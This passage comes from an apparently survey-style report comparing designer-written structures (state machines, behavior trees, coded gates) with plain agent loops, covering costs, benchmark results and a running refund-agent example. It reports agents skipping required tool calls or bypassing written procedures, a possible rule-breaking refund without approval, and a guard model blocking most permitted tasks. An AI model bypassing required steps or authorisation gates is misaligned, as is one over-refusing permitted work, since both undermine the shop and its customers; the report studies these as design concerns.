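Differences between the baselines explain much of this contradiction. In the COBOL study, the model-directed agent had the same job as the fixed pipeline but spent extra tokens on deciding what to do and on open-ended retries. STAGE's baseline was a single agent that often skipped required work. On the longest dispute procedures, it completed only 46% to 70% of the required operations, so part of STAGE's extra cost came from doing the rest. STAGE also used more tokens because it had the model write up its findings and evidence at every node and try again whenever the format was wrong.

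A fairer comparison with the COBOL study holds the graph fixed and changes only who picks the next node. Luo and colleagues' routing ablation did this, with these costs per case:

| Workflow and model | Model picks the next node | Code picks the next node |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.053 | $0.021 |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.193 | $0.319 |
| Card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.083 | $0.027 |
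| Card disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.398 | $0.209 |

Coded routing was cheaper in three of the four cases, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.1, which agrees with Lwin and Kumar. In all four cases, giving each node only its part of the policy cost 26% to 83% less than repeating the full policy. Short prompts also made StateFlow cheap. Coded routing and short prompts therefore tend to lower costs, while extra steps, written evidence and retries raise them, and the net change depends on which effect is larger.

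Cost per case also makes an agent that fails cheaply look better than it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and human review, by the number of successes. With STAGE, GPT-5.6 Luna's model fees per telecom case rose from $0.0089 to $0.0213, a factor of 2.4. Its average success rate also rose, from 45.8% to 95.8%, so model fees per success increased only about 14%, from $0.019 to $0.022. STAGE was cheaper than the baseline in 4 of the 18 comparisons when measured by fees per success, and in 2 when measured by fees per case.

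Constraining the agent may be worthwhile even when it costs more. On card disputes, STAGE with Haiku cost 17 cents more per case and succeeded in 61 more cases per hundred. Each additional success therefore cost less than 30 cents, far less than paying a bank employee to sort out a mishandled dispute.

However, a business could spend the same money in other ways. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes experiments that let each method use as much computation as it needs from those that give every method the same budget. The STAGE and COBOL studies are the first kind, so they don't show what STAGE's baseline could have done with 5 to 14 times the budget, for instance by using a better model. The choice of model made a large difference within STAGE. On Telecom, Luna cost about a fifteenth as much as Haiku and scored 20 points higher on pass^3.

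PolicyGuide's verifier runs alongside a complete agent, so it adds to the cost of model calls unless its guidance shortens the conversation. The verifier alone cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task, and conversations took about 5.5 to 5.8 times as long. About 70% of the verifier's cost came from the text it wrote, since it explains its judgment of each node. A smaller verifier or shorter explanations might reduce the cost, but the researchers did not test either.

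The largest savings come from writing a structure once and using it many times. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs that control the agent and call a model only where needed. On Telecom, this raised pass^4 from 47.4% to 71.9% and cut costs by a factor of about 13 compared with an ordinary agent using the same model. The savings covered the cost of writing the program in fewer than three passes through the tasks. On a set of one-off office tasks, where no program could be reused, the method cost about 2.4 times as much as the ordinary agent and succeeded on 62.4% of tasks, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary agent. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) also found that reusing a stored procedure cut the cost per task by 75% to 82%, not counting the cost of creating it.

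When people write or review the structure, their time can easily cost more than the model fees. If a STAGE graph takes $5,000 of staff time, that adds 50 cents per case over 10,000 cases, which is more than STAGE's model fees in any of the 18 comparisons. Over a million cases, it adds half a cent. A small shop whose refund rules change every few months therefore has to account for authoring costs that a large bank with a stable dispute procedure can ignore.

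## Whether stronger models need less structure

Staff time spent on a structure is wasted if the next model does the task just as well without it. Developers therefore have to judge whether the structure makes up for a weakness that will soon disappear.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known reason to expect stronger models to need less structure comes from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build what they know about a task into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition,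 statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

A state machine for an agent also contains what its designer knows about the task. If the pattern holds, models trained with more computation will learn to do without it. But Sutton's claim is about the long run, and he grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. That may be enough for a shop that needs a refund agent this year.

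### From Agentless to mini-SWE-agent

Software engineering has a good record of what happened as models improved, because many teams tested their systems on SWE-bench. Each task gives a system a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, doubted that the models of the time could direct their own work. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, and it was bad at filtering out misleading information, so one wrong step could distort all the later ones. Agentless instead follows a fixed sequence:

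1. **Localization.** The model reads the problem report and a list of the project's files, and names the suspicious ones. A similarity search adds more. The model then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to places to edit.
2. **Repair.** The model writes 40 candidate patches, ten for each of four guesses about where to edit.
3. **Validation.** The program runs the project's existing tests, along with new tests that the model wrote to reproduce the problem. It uses the results to filter the patches, then picks the most common one that remains.

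Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at $0.70 per task. That was the best result of any open-source system, though some commercial systems did better, the best of them solving 43%. SWE-agent, in which the model chose its own commands, solved 18% to 23% and cost at least twice as much.

The fixed order of steps only partly explains Agentless's result. Agentless solved 77 tasks when Xia and colleagues picked patches by majority vote alone, so running the tests accounted for the other 19 of its 96. A model that directs itself can also run tests, once it is good enough at writing them and reading the results.

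In 2025, mini-SWE-agent took the opposite approach and gave the model little more than a command line and a loop. The SWE-bench team now uses it to compare models, with "no special scaffold structure". The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked:

| Model | System around it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
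| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent with extra tools | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The vendor's own system | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% |

The minimal loop with GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as Agentless with GPT-4o. Both the model and the structure changed, so this comparison doesn't show whether Agentless's fixed sequence would help or hurt GPT-5.5.

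The rows that share a model are more informative. The more elaborate system scored 15.6 points higher than the simpler one with GPT-4o, 10.4 higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.0 higher with Gemini 3 Pro. This shrinking gap is weak evidence that stronger models benefit less from structure, because the systems differ from pair to pair and only Agentless fixed the order of the steps.

The benchmark was also becoming less useful for comparing systems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI had audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, which GPT-5.5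 had nearly reached. Differences between systems' scores have to shrink near such a ceiling, however much structure helps. In Vals AI's archived results, the systems ranked 21st to 32nd all scored between 78% and 82%.

Some of the problems and solutions were also in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a fix doesn't need a localization step to find the file.

### Whether small errors still add up

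Qi and colleagues argue in *LLM-as-Code* that better models will not make structure unnecessary, because even small errors compound over a long run. The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the length of the task. If each step independently has a 2% chance of error, about half of all runs contain an error by step 34. At 0.1%, this takes 693 steps, and at 0.01%, about 6,900. A six-step refund would be free of errors 99.4% of the time at the 0.1% rate. A stronger model therefore moves the problem to longer tasks, and a business with short tasks may never notice it.

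The calculation also treats every error as final. Suppose instead that an agent goes off track with probability *e* at each step and, while off track, notices and recovers with probability *q*. In a long run, the chance that it is on track at any given moment settles at

q / (e + q)

With *e* = 2% and *q* = 20%, this is about 91%, however long the run. Without recovery, 13% of runs would still be on track after 100 steps.

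Qi and colleagues consider agents that reflect and retry, but argue that failures still compound because the model decides whether to retry, what to retry and when to stop. This is true of errors the agent never notices or can't undo. A coding agent can reverse a bad edit, but the original calculation still holds for payments because a refund agent can't take them back.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how often agents recover from failed tool calls, using five models on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, a plain loop still reached the right answer 38% of the time after a tool call had failed, compared with 57% and 51% for two versions with more structure. So models do repair errors when they control their own steps, but structure may help. These figures cover only errors that a tool reported, which are the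 easiest to notice.

Qi and colleagues support their case with an agent that operates a desktop computer. When code controlled the loop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The comparison covers only three areas of the benchmark, and the leaderboard runs may have differed in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show whether a stronger model would gain less from having code control the loop.

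### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Earlier results leave the trend unclear. StateFlow's gain was somewhat smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and in the COBOL study, fixed control barely changed the accuracy of three much newer models. Several 2026 experiments use the same strong model throughout and vary the harness, meaning the whole program around the model.

#### Machine learning competitions

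Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran the most thorough study, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They entered agents in past machine learning competitions, giving each run 24 hours and one graphics card. They added features to the agents one at a time, mainly using GLM 5.2, a leading open-weight model.

Letting the model read files and run code itself, instead of returning a finished script, made the largest difference, and little else helped. Four rules for choosing which earlier solution to build on gave similar results. Helper agents and parallel agents did not significantly improve results. Parallel agents that could message each other won medals in 33.3% of competitions, compared with 55.7% for a single agent.

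Brilliantov and colleagues then compared the single agent with four published systems. With GLM 5.2, the single agent won medals in 62.5% of competitions, while the best of the other systems won them in 47.1%. A system with a hard-coded search did better than the single agent only with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and that difference could be due to chance. In records of the runs, the stronger models built one solution and kept improving it, reusing their earlier code and trying unusual techniques, which may be why they didn't need the search.

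The simple agent had some structure too. Until time ran out, the program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped, so the model didn't control when the work ended. The task also suited an agent with few constraints, because the agent could score its own attempts on validation data and had few ways to do harm.

#### Programming

On programming tasks, extra tools and instructions also did little for the strongest models. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 tasks, three times each. Both solved 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent. With the coding products their developers sell, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% and Opus 5 solved 69.8%, or three and nine fewer of the 159 runs. The model also chooses its own steps in those products, so the result is more about extra tools and instructions than fixed sequences of steps.

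*Beyond the Model* (2026) covers ten models, two harnesses and three kinds of programming task. When the task was to fix a reported problem, complex harnesses mainly helped weaker models, and the benefit fell as models improved. A modest harness still added 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro over mini-SWE-agent. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, offers an explanation. A better model makes fewer errors for a scaffold to correct, but the scaffold can still break answers the model would have got right.

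#### General questions

Starace found the opposite trend in one family of models. The study had predicted, before any data came in, that stronger models would gain less from structure. One of its structured versions divides the work among a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that reviews progress, with the same model in all three roles. On the harder questions, its gains over a plain loop were:

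| Model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 |

Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, gained the most, rising from 56% to 84%. The gains for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from zero, so a developer can't assume a structure that helps one leading model will help another. On the easier questions, only Sonnet clearly gained.

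Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the benefit. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before acting, and a separate planner may partly replace that reasoning. The plain loop also had a web browser, while the structured versions had a search tool, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

#### Customer service

Customer service is closer to the refund agent, and the strongest models still have room to improve there. Claude Opus 5.5 in a plain loop can do almost every telecom task but solves only about three quarters of them on all three tries, so it lacks consistency, which a structure might supply. Luo and colleagues' large gains with STAGE don't show whether structure would help the strongest models, because they come from GPT-5.6 Luna and smaller models.

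Scores are much lower when the agent must also find the relevant policy in a collection of documents. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reproduces results from τ-Knowledge, a test of this kind. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, solved about 25% of tasks in a single run when they searched for the documents themselves. When they were given the right documents, they solved 33% and 40%, respectively. A structure that only supplied the right documents would therefore not have prevented most of the failures.

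Across these experiments, as models get stronger, the benefit of structure shrinks for programming and disappears for machine learning competitions, but it persists or grows for Claude models on hard general questions. Few of the experiments test a fixed order of steps, so they are better evidence about elaborate harnesses in general than about state machines or behavior trees.

### Compensation and permission

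All these experiments measure how well structure compensates for a model's mistakes. A designer may also use structure to enforce permissions when someone other than the model has the right to decide.

The designer can tell the two apart by asking whether the shop would remove a given part if the model never made a mistake. The shop could drop the short instructions for each state and the rule that the agent looks up the order before discussing it. It would keep the supervisor's approval, because even a model that could predict every decision the supervisor would make has no authority to make those decisions. Sutton's chess example has the same division, since the programs that did without human strategy still had to make legal moves.

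A coded gate is useful even when a model seems to obey the rule stated in its prompt, because it is hard to rule out rare violations by testing. Huyut's plain loops never broke an explicit order rule in 144 episodes, but a model that breaks the rule in 2% of episodes would still have about a one in twenty chance of such a clean record. For a shop with 100,000 refunds a year, that rate would mean 2,000 unauthorised payments. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 test runs without a violation, and it would have to repeat them for each new model. The gate takes a few lines of code and works with any model.

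Test customers also tend to be honest, so a model that handles them perfectly may still fail when a customer lies persistently. *PolicyGuide* tests both ordinary and manipulative users, and it separates following a workflow faithfully from preventing actions that the policy forbids.

Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one, and a capable model may have reason to skip that action. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, compared three systems that turn diagrams of business processes into agents. The finished agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and chose their own tool calls. Their most common error was leaving out a required call, and agents from the two general-purpose systems tended to answer as soon as they had enough information. The best group made exactly the prescribed calls in only 57.7% of runs. Newer models would probably do better.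 But a bank may have to send a notice that does nothing to solve the customer's problem, and a model that aims only to solve the problem has no reason to send it. Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed graph could have run the same processes.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which gates a developer can remove. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that companies need safety scaffolding that benchmarks don't measure. If a benchmark counts only completed tasks, removing an approval step can raise the score.

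With a strong enough model, the shop could replace the refund agent's state machine with a plain loop and keep the gate on `issue_refund`. The model would decide when to look up the order, what to ask and how to explain a refusal. The payment service would still reject the headphones refund until the program records a supervisor's approval.

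## Where designer-written structure fails on open tasks

A gate on `issue_refund` works because the shop knows in advance what a legitimate refund looks like. Other tasks are open, meaning nobody can list all their steps, situations or success tests beforehand. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes conventional workflow software as a closed world, in which the designer has to anticipate every deviation and draw it into the diagram. A few common kinds of case then run automatically, and staff handle the many rarer ones by hand.

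### A gift recipient asks for a refund

Suppose someone was given the headphones as a present and asks the shop's agent for a refund. They have the order number from the gift slip, but the order is on the giver's account. `verify_identity` compares the recipient's details with that account and returns "not verified".

| Structure | What the program does next | How the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|
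| State machine | Stays in Identify and asks for the details again | It doesn't, unless the designer added a limit on attempts |
| Behavior tree | Tries three times, then moves on to Explain refusal | With a refusal, although nobody has looked at the order |
| Planner | Finds the same plan again, starting with the identity check | It doesn't, or the planner finds no plan if a fact rules out a second attempt |

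A human supervisor could make an exception, but in all three structures the agent can ask a supervisor only after the customer has passed the identity check, which this customer can't do.

The recipient may also know the giver's email address and enter it. The identity check then succeeds, the order is eligible, and the agent issues the refund. The agent has followed every rule, but if the shop sends refunds to the original card, the money goes to the giver, who learns that the recipient returned the present.

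The designer can add a state, a branch or an action for gifts afterwards, but that doesn't help this customer.

The agent may also lack an action it needs. *From Literal to Liberal*, a 2025 paper on how models handle exceptions to rules, includes a similar scenario. A store accepts no returns without a receipt, a customer brings back an unopened gift that only this store sells, and the assistant must decide whether to offer store credit. The refund agent can't offer it, because none of its five tools issues credit. A planner can combine existing actions in new ways, but it can't invent one. The shop may not have decided whether gift recipients should get credit, in which case the programmer has no policy to encode.

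### Orders, steps and goals that don't fit

A structure may contain every action the task needs and still prevent the agent from taking them in a useful order. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open-weight models written procedures from 13 business domains. One version put the whole procedure in the model's prompt. In the other, a server released one step at a time, so the model couldn't look ahead.

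In pilot runs on customer service cases, the step-by-step version did 14 points worse. Its instructions checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether the case was already resolved, so the model picked "escalated" too early. A model that can read the whole procedure might notice such a mistake and work around it. Putting the "resolved" check first cut the difference to 4 points.

Steps can also be too small. In the main experiment, step-by-step delivery raised the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. But the three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy, partly because they could no longer reach correct answers through shortcuts. The largest losses came in branching procedures where the model needed to look ahead. Averaged over the four models, accuracy fell by 21.6 points on video classification and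 by 14 points on one version of a referral abuse check, counting only answers from runs that followed the procedure. Some domains had as few as 30 tasks, so the figures for single domains are rough.

When a step is too large, the model has to make decisions that the designer meant to make. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. An agent may not know how to treat an expense of exactly $250, where to find the manager's ID, or which software function requests the approval. Experienced staff know these things but never wrote them down. StateFlow's household agent had a similar problem, and splitting its broadest states raised its success rate.

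A goal may also have no test that a program can run. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build whatever they like. Code can check whether the player owns a diamond pickaxe, but not whether the player has built a house. The model couldn't see the game, so a person looked at the half-finished house and described what was wrong with it.

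### Recognizing that a case lies outside

The identity check can't distinguish a gift recipient from a thief or a customer who mistyped an address, because it returns "not verified" for all three. An agent can treat the gift request differently only if something reads what the customer wrote, and in these agents that is usually the model.

A catch-all state doesn't remove this difficulty. Peng and colleagues reserve a state called "Other" for whatever a character's listed states don't cover, but a model still has to answer the yes/no questions that decide when to enter it. They suggest using a small, fast model for this. A request that no designer foresaw may be unlike anything in the model's instructions, which makes a wrong answer more likely.

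Requests outside the structure are even harder to recognize when they are rare. Suppose 3% of 10,000 requests lie outside it, and the model recognizes 90% of these but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones.

- Of the 300 unusual requests, it flags 270 and misses 30.
- Of the 9,700 ordinary requests, it flags 485.

Only 270 of the 755 flagged requests (36%) are then unusual. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more unusual requests.

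This problem can be large when a model acts as the guard. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested agents in seven customer service domains where the written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. When a second model judged every tool call, the system blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones. An agent that just had the procedure in its prompt blocked 94% and completed 64%. Rules compiled into code also blocked 98%, but they cover only what somebody has written down. SharedKV-BT's "abstain" option involved a similar trade-off.

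Code can detect some signs of trouble by counting, without relying on a model's judgment. Examples are three failed identity checks, or ten messages without leaving a state. A rule like this would catch the recipient who is stuck in the Identify state, but it would miss the one who typed in the giver's address, because that conversation looks normal.

### FlowAgent and conversations that leave the procedure

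*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai et al., 2025) measures how well an agent copes when a user departs from the workflow. In its main example, an agent that books hospital appointments has to check the hospital, then the department, then the free slots before it can register the patient. If the patient stops halfway to ask about an illness, a state machine needs extra transitions out of the booking and back.

FlowAgent lets the model choose any step whose preconditions are met. Before each choice, the program gives the model a list of steps that are not yet available, and it rejects the choice if the model picks one of them anyway. The step `answer_out_of_workflow_questions` has no preconditions, so the model can use it at any time.

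To measure compliance, Shi and colleagues ran ordinary conversations with a simulated user and recorded how often the agent achieved the user's main goals. They also measured the share of smaller tasks completed and the accuracy of the tool calls. To measure flexibility, they applied the same measures to conversations in which the user did one of the following:

- **Intent switching:** the user changes or cancels the request, for example by asking for a different hospital.
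- **Procedure jumping:** the user skips a step or goes back to an earlier one.
- **Irrelevant answering:** the user avoids a question or changes the subject.

The table gives success rates with GPT-4o. The plain agents had the workflow in their prompts as ordinary text, code or a flowchart, and the table shows whichever format did best.

| Test set | FlowAgent, ordinary | Plain agent, ordinary | FlowAgent, with departures | Plain agent, with departures |
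|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 67.7% | 62.5% | 32.0% | 18.2% |
| STAR | 42.8% | 40.2% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| SGD | 32.8% | 34.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% |

FlowAgent handled the departures better than the plain agents on all three sets. FlowAgent's success rate still fell by more than half on the in-house set and by more than three quarters on the other two, though the paper calls the decline "slight". That word is somewhat more accurate for the share of smaller tasks completed on the in-house set, which fell from 85.1% to 75.2%.

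Some of FlowAgent's gain in flexibility may also come from its prompt, which instructed it to answer questions beyond the workflow and keep the conversation going. The plain agents' prompt instructed them to apologize and decline such questions.

FlowAgent more often failed to finish the whole task after the interruptions, but single replies were less of a problem. In a separate test with Qwen2-72B on the in-house set, it gave an acceptable reply to 71.7% of the departures and 68.4% of the ordinary messages. Replies to departures were easier because they needed fewer tool calls.

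The rejections and the advance warnings both seem to help. Shi and colleagues removed the rejections first, then the warnings as well. On the in-house set, success fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, then to 43.8%. On SGD, most of the loss came from removing the rejections. The full system's scores in this test don't match those in the main results.

Later systems keep the agent's place in the procedure outside the conversation. *FloCA* (2026), which guides users through troubleshooting flowcharts, stores the current node, answers side questions and then resumes from that node. *PolicyGuide* also stores its place in the graph and drops requests that the customer abandons. It reached a pass^4 of 67.5% on 40 telecom tasks, compared with 35.0% for FlowAgent's method. Those tasks test long procedures more than interruptions, so the results don't show which system is more flexible.

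All these users eventually want something the workflow can do. If FlowAgent ran the shop, the gift recipient would probably reach `answer_out_of_workflow_questions`, where the model could apologize or sympathize but couldn't issue store credit.

### Fixed and self-written actions in Minecraft

Voyager was an early attempt to let a language model write its own missing actions. Its loop went as follows:

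1. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the character's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
2. It wrote a program for the task, using up to five earlier programs that seemed relevant.
3. The game ran the program and returned any errors, such as missing planks.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was done. If not, the first one revised the program, for up to four rounds.
5. Voyager stored each successful program as a new skill.

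Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs, but never did so without its stored skills.

Removing the second instance of GPT-4, which judged whether a task had succeeded, cut the number of items found by 73%. But it sometimes failed to recognize a success, for example when the only evidence that the character had killed a spider was the string it had collected. GPT-4 also proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game. Wang and colleagues still relied on people to write the basic commands for moving, mining and crafting.

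In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) compared agents that use fixed actions with agents that write their own, using the same models. Their system, PSN, writes its own skills. When a task fails, a model traces the failure through the skills involved and repairs the faulty ones, leaving reliable skills mostly alone. ADAM chooses among 47 human-written skills. The table shows how many runs reached each goal.

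| System | Source of the skills | Diamond tool, GPT-5-mini | Diamond tool, Qwen3-Coder-Next | Obsidian, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAM | 47 written by people | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Voyager | Written by the model | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| PSN | Written and repaired by the model | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

With GPT-5-mini, the fixed set of actions did better than the one Voyager wrote for itself, so the freedom to write new actions was not enough. Repair seems to matter more, because PSN without it never made a diamond tool in three runs. The samples are small, and even PSN reached obsidian, the hardest goal, only once. ADAM's failure with the weaker model doesn't show that it had too few skills, because it also relied on the model to work out what each skill needed and produced.

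A larger fixed set of skills was the most reliable on familiar goals. In one test, Odyssey, an agent with 183 hand-written skills, reached all six milestones on the first attempt. PSN reached 67% on the first attempt and all six by the third. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Odyssey's developers took some of those skills from Voyager, and a small model without the skill library mostly failed to write working code.

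These milestones form a known sequence, so reaching them is only a partly open task. PSN could also fail a third of them at first because a failed attempt in the game used only time and tokens. The refund agent can't learn to issue store credit by practicing on real customers, so anyone who let it write new actions would need a test copy of the shop.

### Ways out of the structure

If an agent can't write the missing action, its designer can provide an exit for cases that don't fit.

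| Exit | What the designer still knows in advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over to a person | The agent will take no further action | Staff time and waiting |
| A free-running node with limited tools | Which tools may run, but not in what order | The agent can discuss more problems than it can solve |
| Returning to the plain agent | Only what gates outside the agent enforce | The order of steps and the record of them |

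#### Handing over to a person

Handing flagged requests to staff keeps every guarantee about the agent, but false alarms waste staff time. If each of the 755 flagged requests takes ten minutes, staff spend about 126 hours on them, almost two thirds of it on requests the agent could have handled.

The person also needs more authority than the agent has. An employee with only the same five tools can't give the gift recipient store credit either. Fournier and Limonad note that staff who face such limits often work around the official process.

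#### A free-running node with limited tools

A free-running node is a part of the structure in which the model chooses its own steps. Fournier and Limonad's system, CUGA FLO, lets a model change the procedure itself. The workflow software pauses at points the designer selected, and a model reads a written policy, the state of the case and its history. The model can then recommend changes such as skipping, adding or swapping tasks. A separate list specifies which kinds of change are allowed.

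Fournier and Limonad argue that policies can cover an unlimited range of situations because they don't list each path. Their one demonstration, a small loan approval example, doesn't show how often a model would choose well. Permission to skip tasks can also invalidate a proof about the original diagram. If the model may skip the identity check, the designer has to add that skip as a transition and search for unsafe paths again.

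The refund agent's free node could include messages, `fetch_order` and `ask_supervisor`, but not `issue_refund`. The model could ask the recipient about the gift slip, look up the headphones and consult a supervisor. If the supervisor approved, the payment service would still reject the refund because nobody had verified the account holder's identity, so a person would have to settle the case by hand.

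Even a read-only tool can do harm here. `fetch_order` returns the price, which the giver may not want the recipient to know. The free node would need a version that returns only the item and the delivery date.

#### Returning to the plain agent

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out a written plan and checks each step's result. If a step fails too many times, the system uses a plain model response instead so the plan can finish. This may be acceptable for a travel itinerary, but in a refund procedure it would give the agent the most freedom at the step where its work had just failed the checks.

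*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) describes a personal assistant that matches each request to a library of tested workflows, and compares several ways to handle a request that matches none. In the strictest version, the user waits while a team of software engineering agents builds a new workflow. A looser version chains existing workflows, although the combination may be untested. The most flexible version runs a plain agent immediately while the team builds a workflow for next time. The first user gets only the reliability of a plain agent, but later users benefit from the new workflow.

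Schabert and Peters measured how unpredictable a model can be when it has a procedure only in its prompt. The smallest of their four models used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per domain, and 44 for one procedure. On a business-vetting task, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had bypassed the procedure. A designer who returns an agent to the plain loop therefore can't assume from a right answer that the agent did the required checks.

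### Writing and repairing the structure

Designers can also make exits rarer by covering more cases, but somebody has to write and maintain the additions. A first version can be quick to build. In the *FlowForge* (2025) user study, participants took 9.9 minutes on average to create and run their first workflow with a visual design tool, and 18 minutes with a simpler one. Two participants never got a workflow running with the simpler tool. The study was small, and a workflow that runs may still handle many cases wrongly.

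Getting a procedure right takes further work. Before their main experiment, Schabert and Peters corrected procedures in four domains, which had wrong tool names, mismatched data formats and faulty branches. Once they had records of each step, an agent fixed the faulty ordering in the customer service procedure in under a minute. They found these faults on the same tasks they used in the final evaluation, so the corrected procedures may fit those tasks unusually well. Neither study followed a structure through months of changing rules.

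Such repairs depend on records that show what went wrong. The shop's log would contain three failed identity checks for the gift recipient, just as it would for a customer who had forgotten which email address they used. Unless someone reads the conversation, the designer won't learn that the structure needs a case for gifts.

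## Structures written by models or extracted from logs

A model can help write and repair a structure, or a program can build one from logs of earlier runs. In either case, the designer needs to know how much of the structure a person can check before the agent acts on it.

| Source of the structure | When it stops changing | What a person can review beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the task | Before the run | The whole structure |
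| Repeated play in a game | After several rounds of trial and revision | The version from the last round |
| The run itself | When the run ends | Only the permitted actions and types of node |
| Logs of earlier runs | Before the run, with later updates | The structure and the logs behind it |

### Generation from a description

Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, let a person tell a robot what to do in ordinary language, and a coding agent writes the behavior tree. The agent first requests a "contract" from the robot's software, which contains:

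- the robot's skills and the parameters each one takes
- the permitted control nodes, such as sequences and fallbacks
- templates for common patterns, such as searching several places for an object

The agent then submits a tree. The robot's software checks that the tree has the right format, contains only permitted nodes, and calls only existing skills with parameters of the right type. If the check fails, the agent receives the error and can try again, up to five times.

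The check works as intended, but passing it doesn't mean a tree will complete its task. In 110 simulated tasks without the templates, the first tree from Gemma4:31b, a small open model, passed the check 97 times, but the robot completed only 55 tasks. With the templates, it completed 91. The templates made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose trees completed 101 tasks without them and 106 with them.

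Salfity and colleagues also tried ten requests that the robot had no skills for. The models refused between five and seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. For the rest, they mostly wrote a valid tree for a similar task, such as driving somewhere and waiting when asked to call the elevator. A model that writes refund procedures might likewise use `issue_refund` for a gift recipient who wants store credit, because it is the closest action available.

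A person could catch this by reading the tree first. Salfity and colleagues suggest such a review, or a plain-language summary, but tested neither. Their system is meant for people who don't know how the robot works, many of whom couldn't judge a behavior tree either.

Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *MetaAgent*, generate one state machine for a whole type of task, so a reviewer has far less to read:

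1. A designer model reads a general description, such as software development, and defines the agents it needs, with their instructions and tools.
2. It writes the states, assigns an agent to each, and describes in words when to move from one state to another.
3. A model compares the states in pairs and merges those whose agents have similar roles, until no pair is left to merge.

During a run, a second model call judges whether an agent's output meets one of the written conditions. If it meets none, the agent gets feedback and stays in the same state.

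With GPT-4o, the generated machine passed 85% of the checks on five small software projects, with only four checks per project. MetaGPT, which follows a sequence of steps designed by people, passed 35%. The first drafts of the machine had too many states, and without merging states, the score fell to 65%. Without transitions back to earlier states, it fell to 35%, because a tester that found a bug couldn't return the work to the programmer. On machine learning tasks, MetaAgent scored 0.83, slightly below the 0.86 of the best system designed by people.

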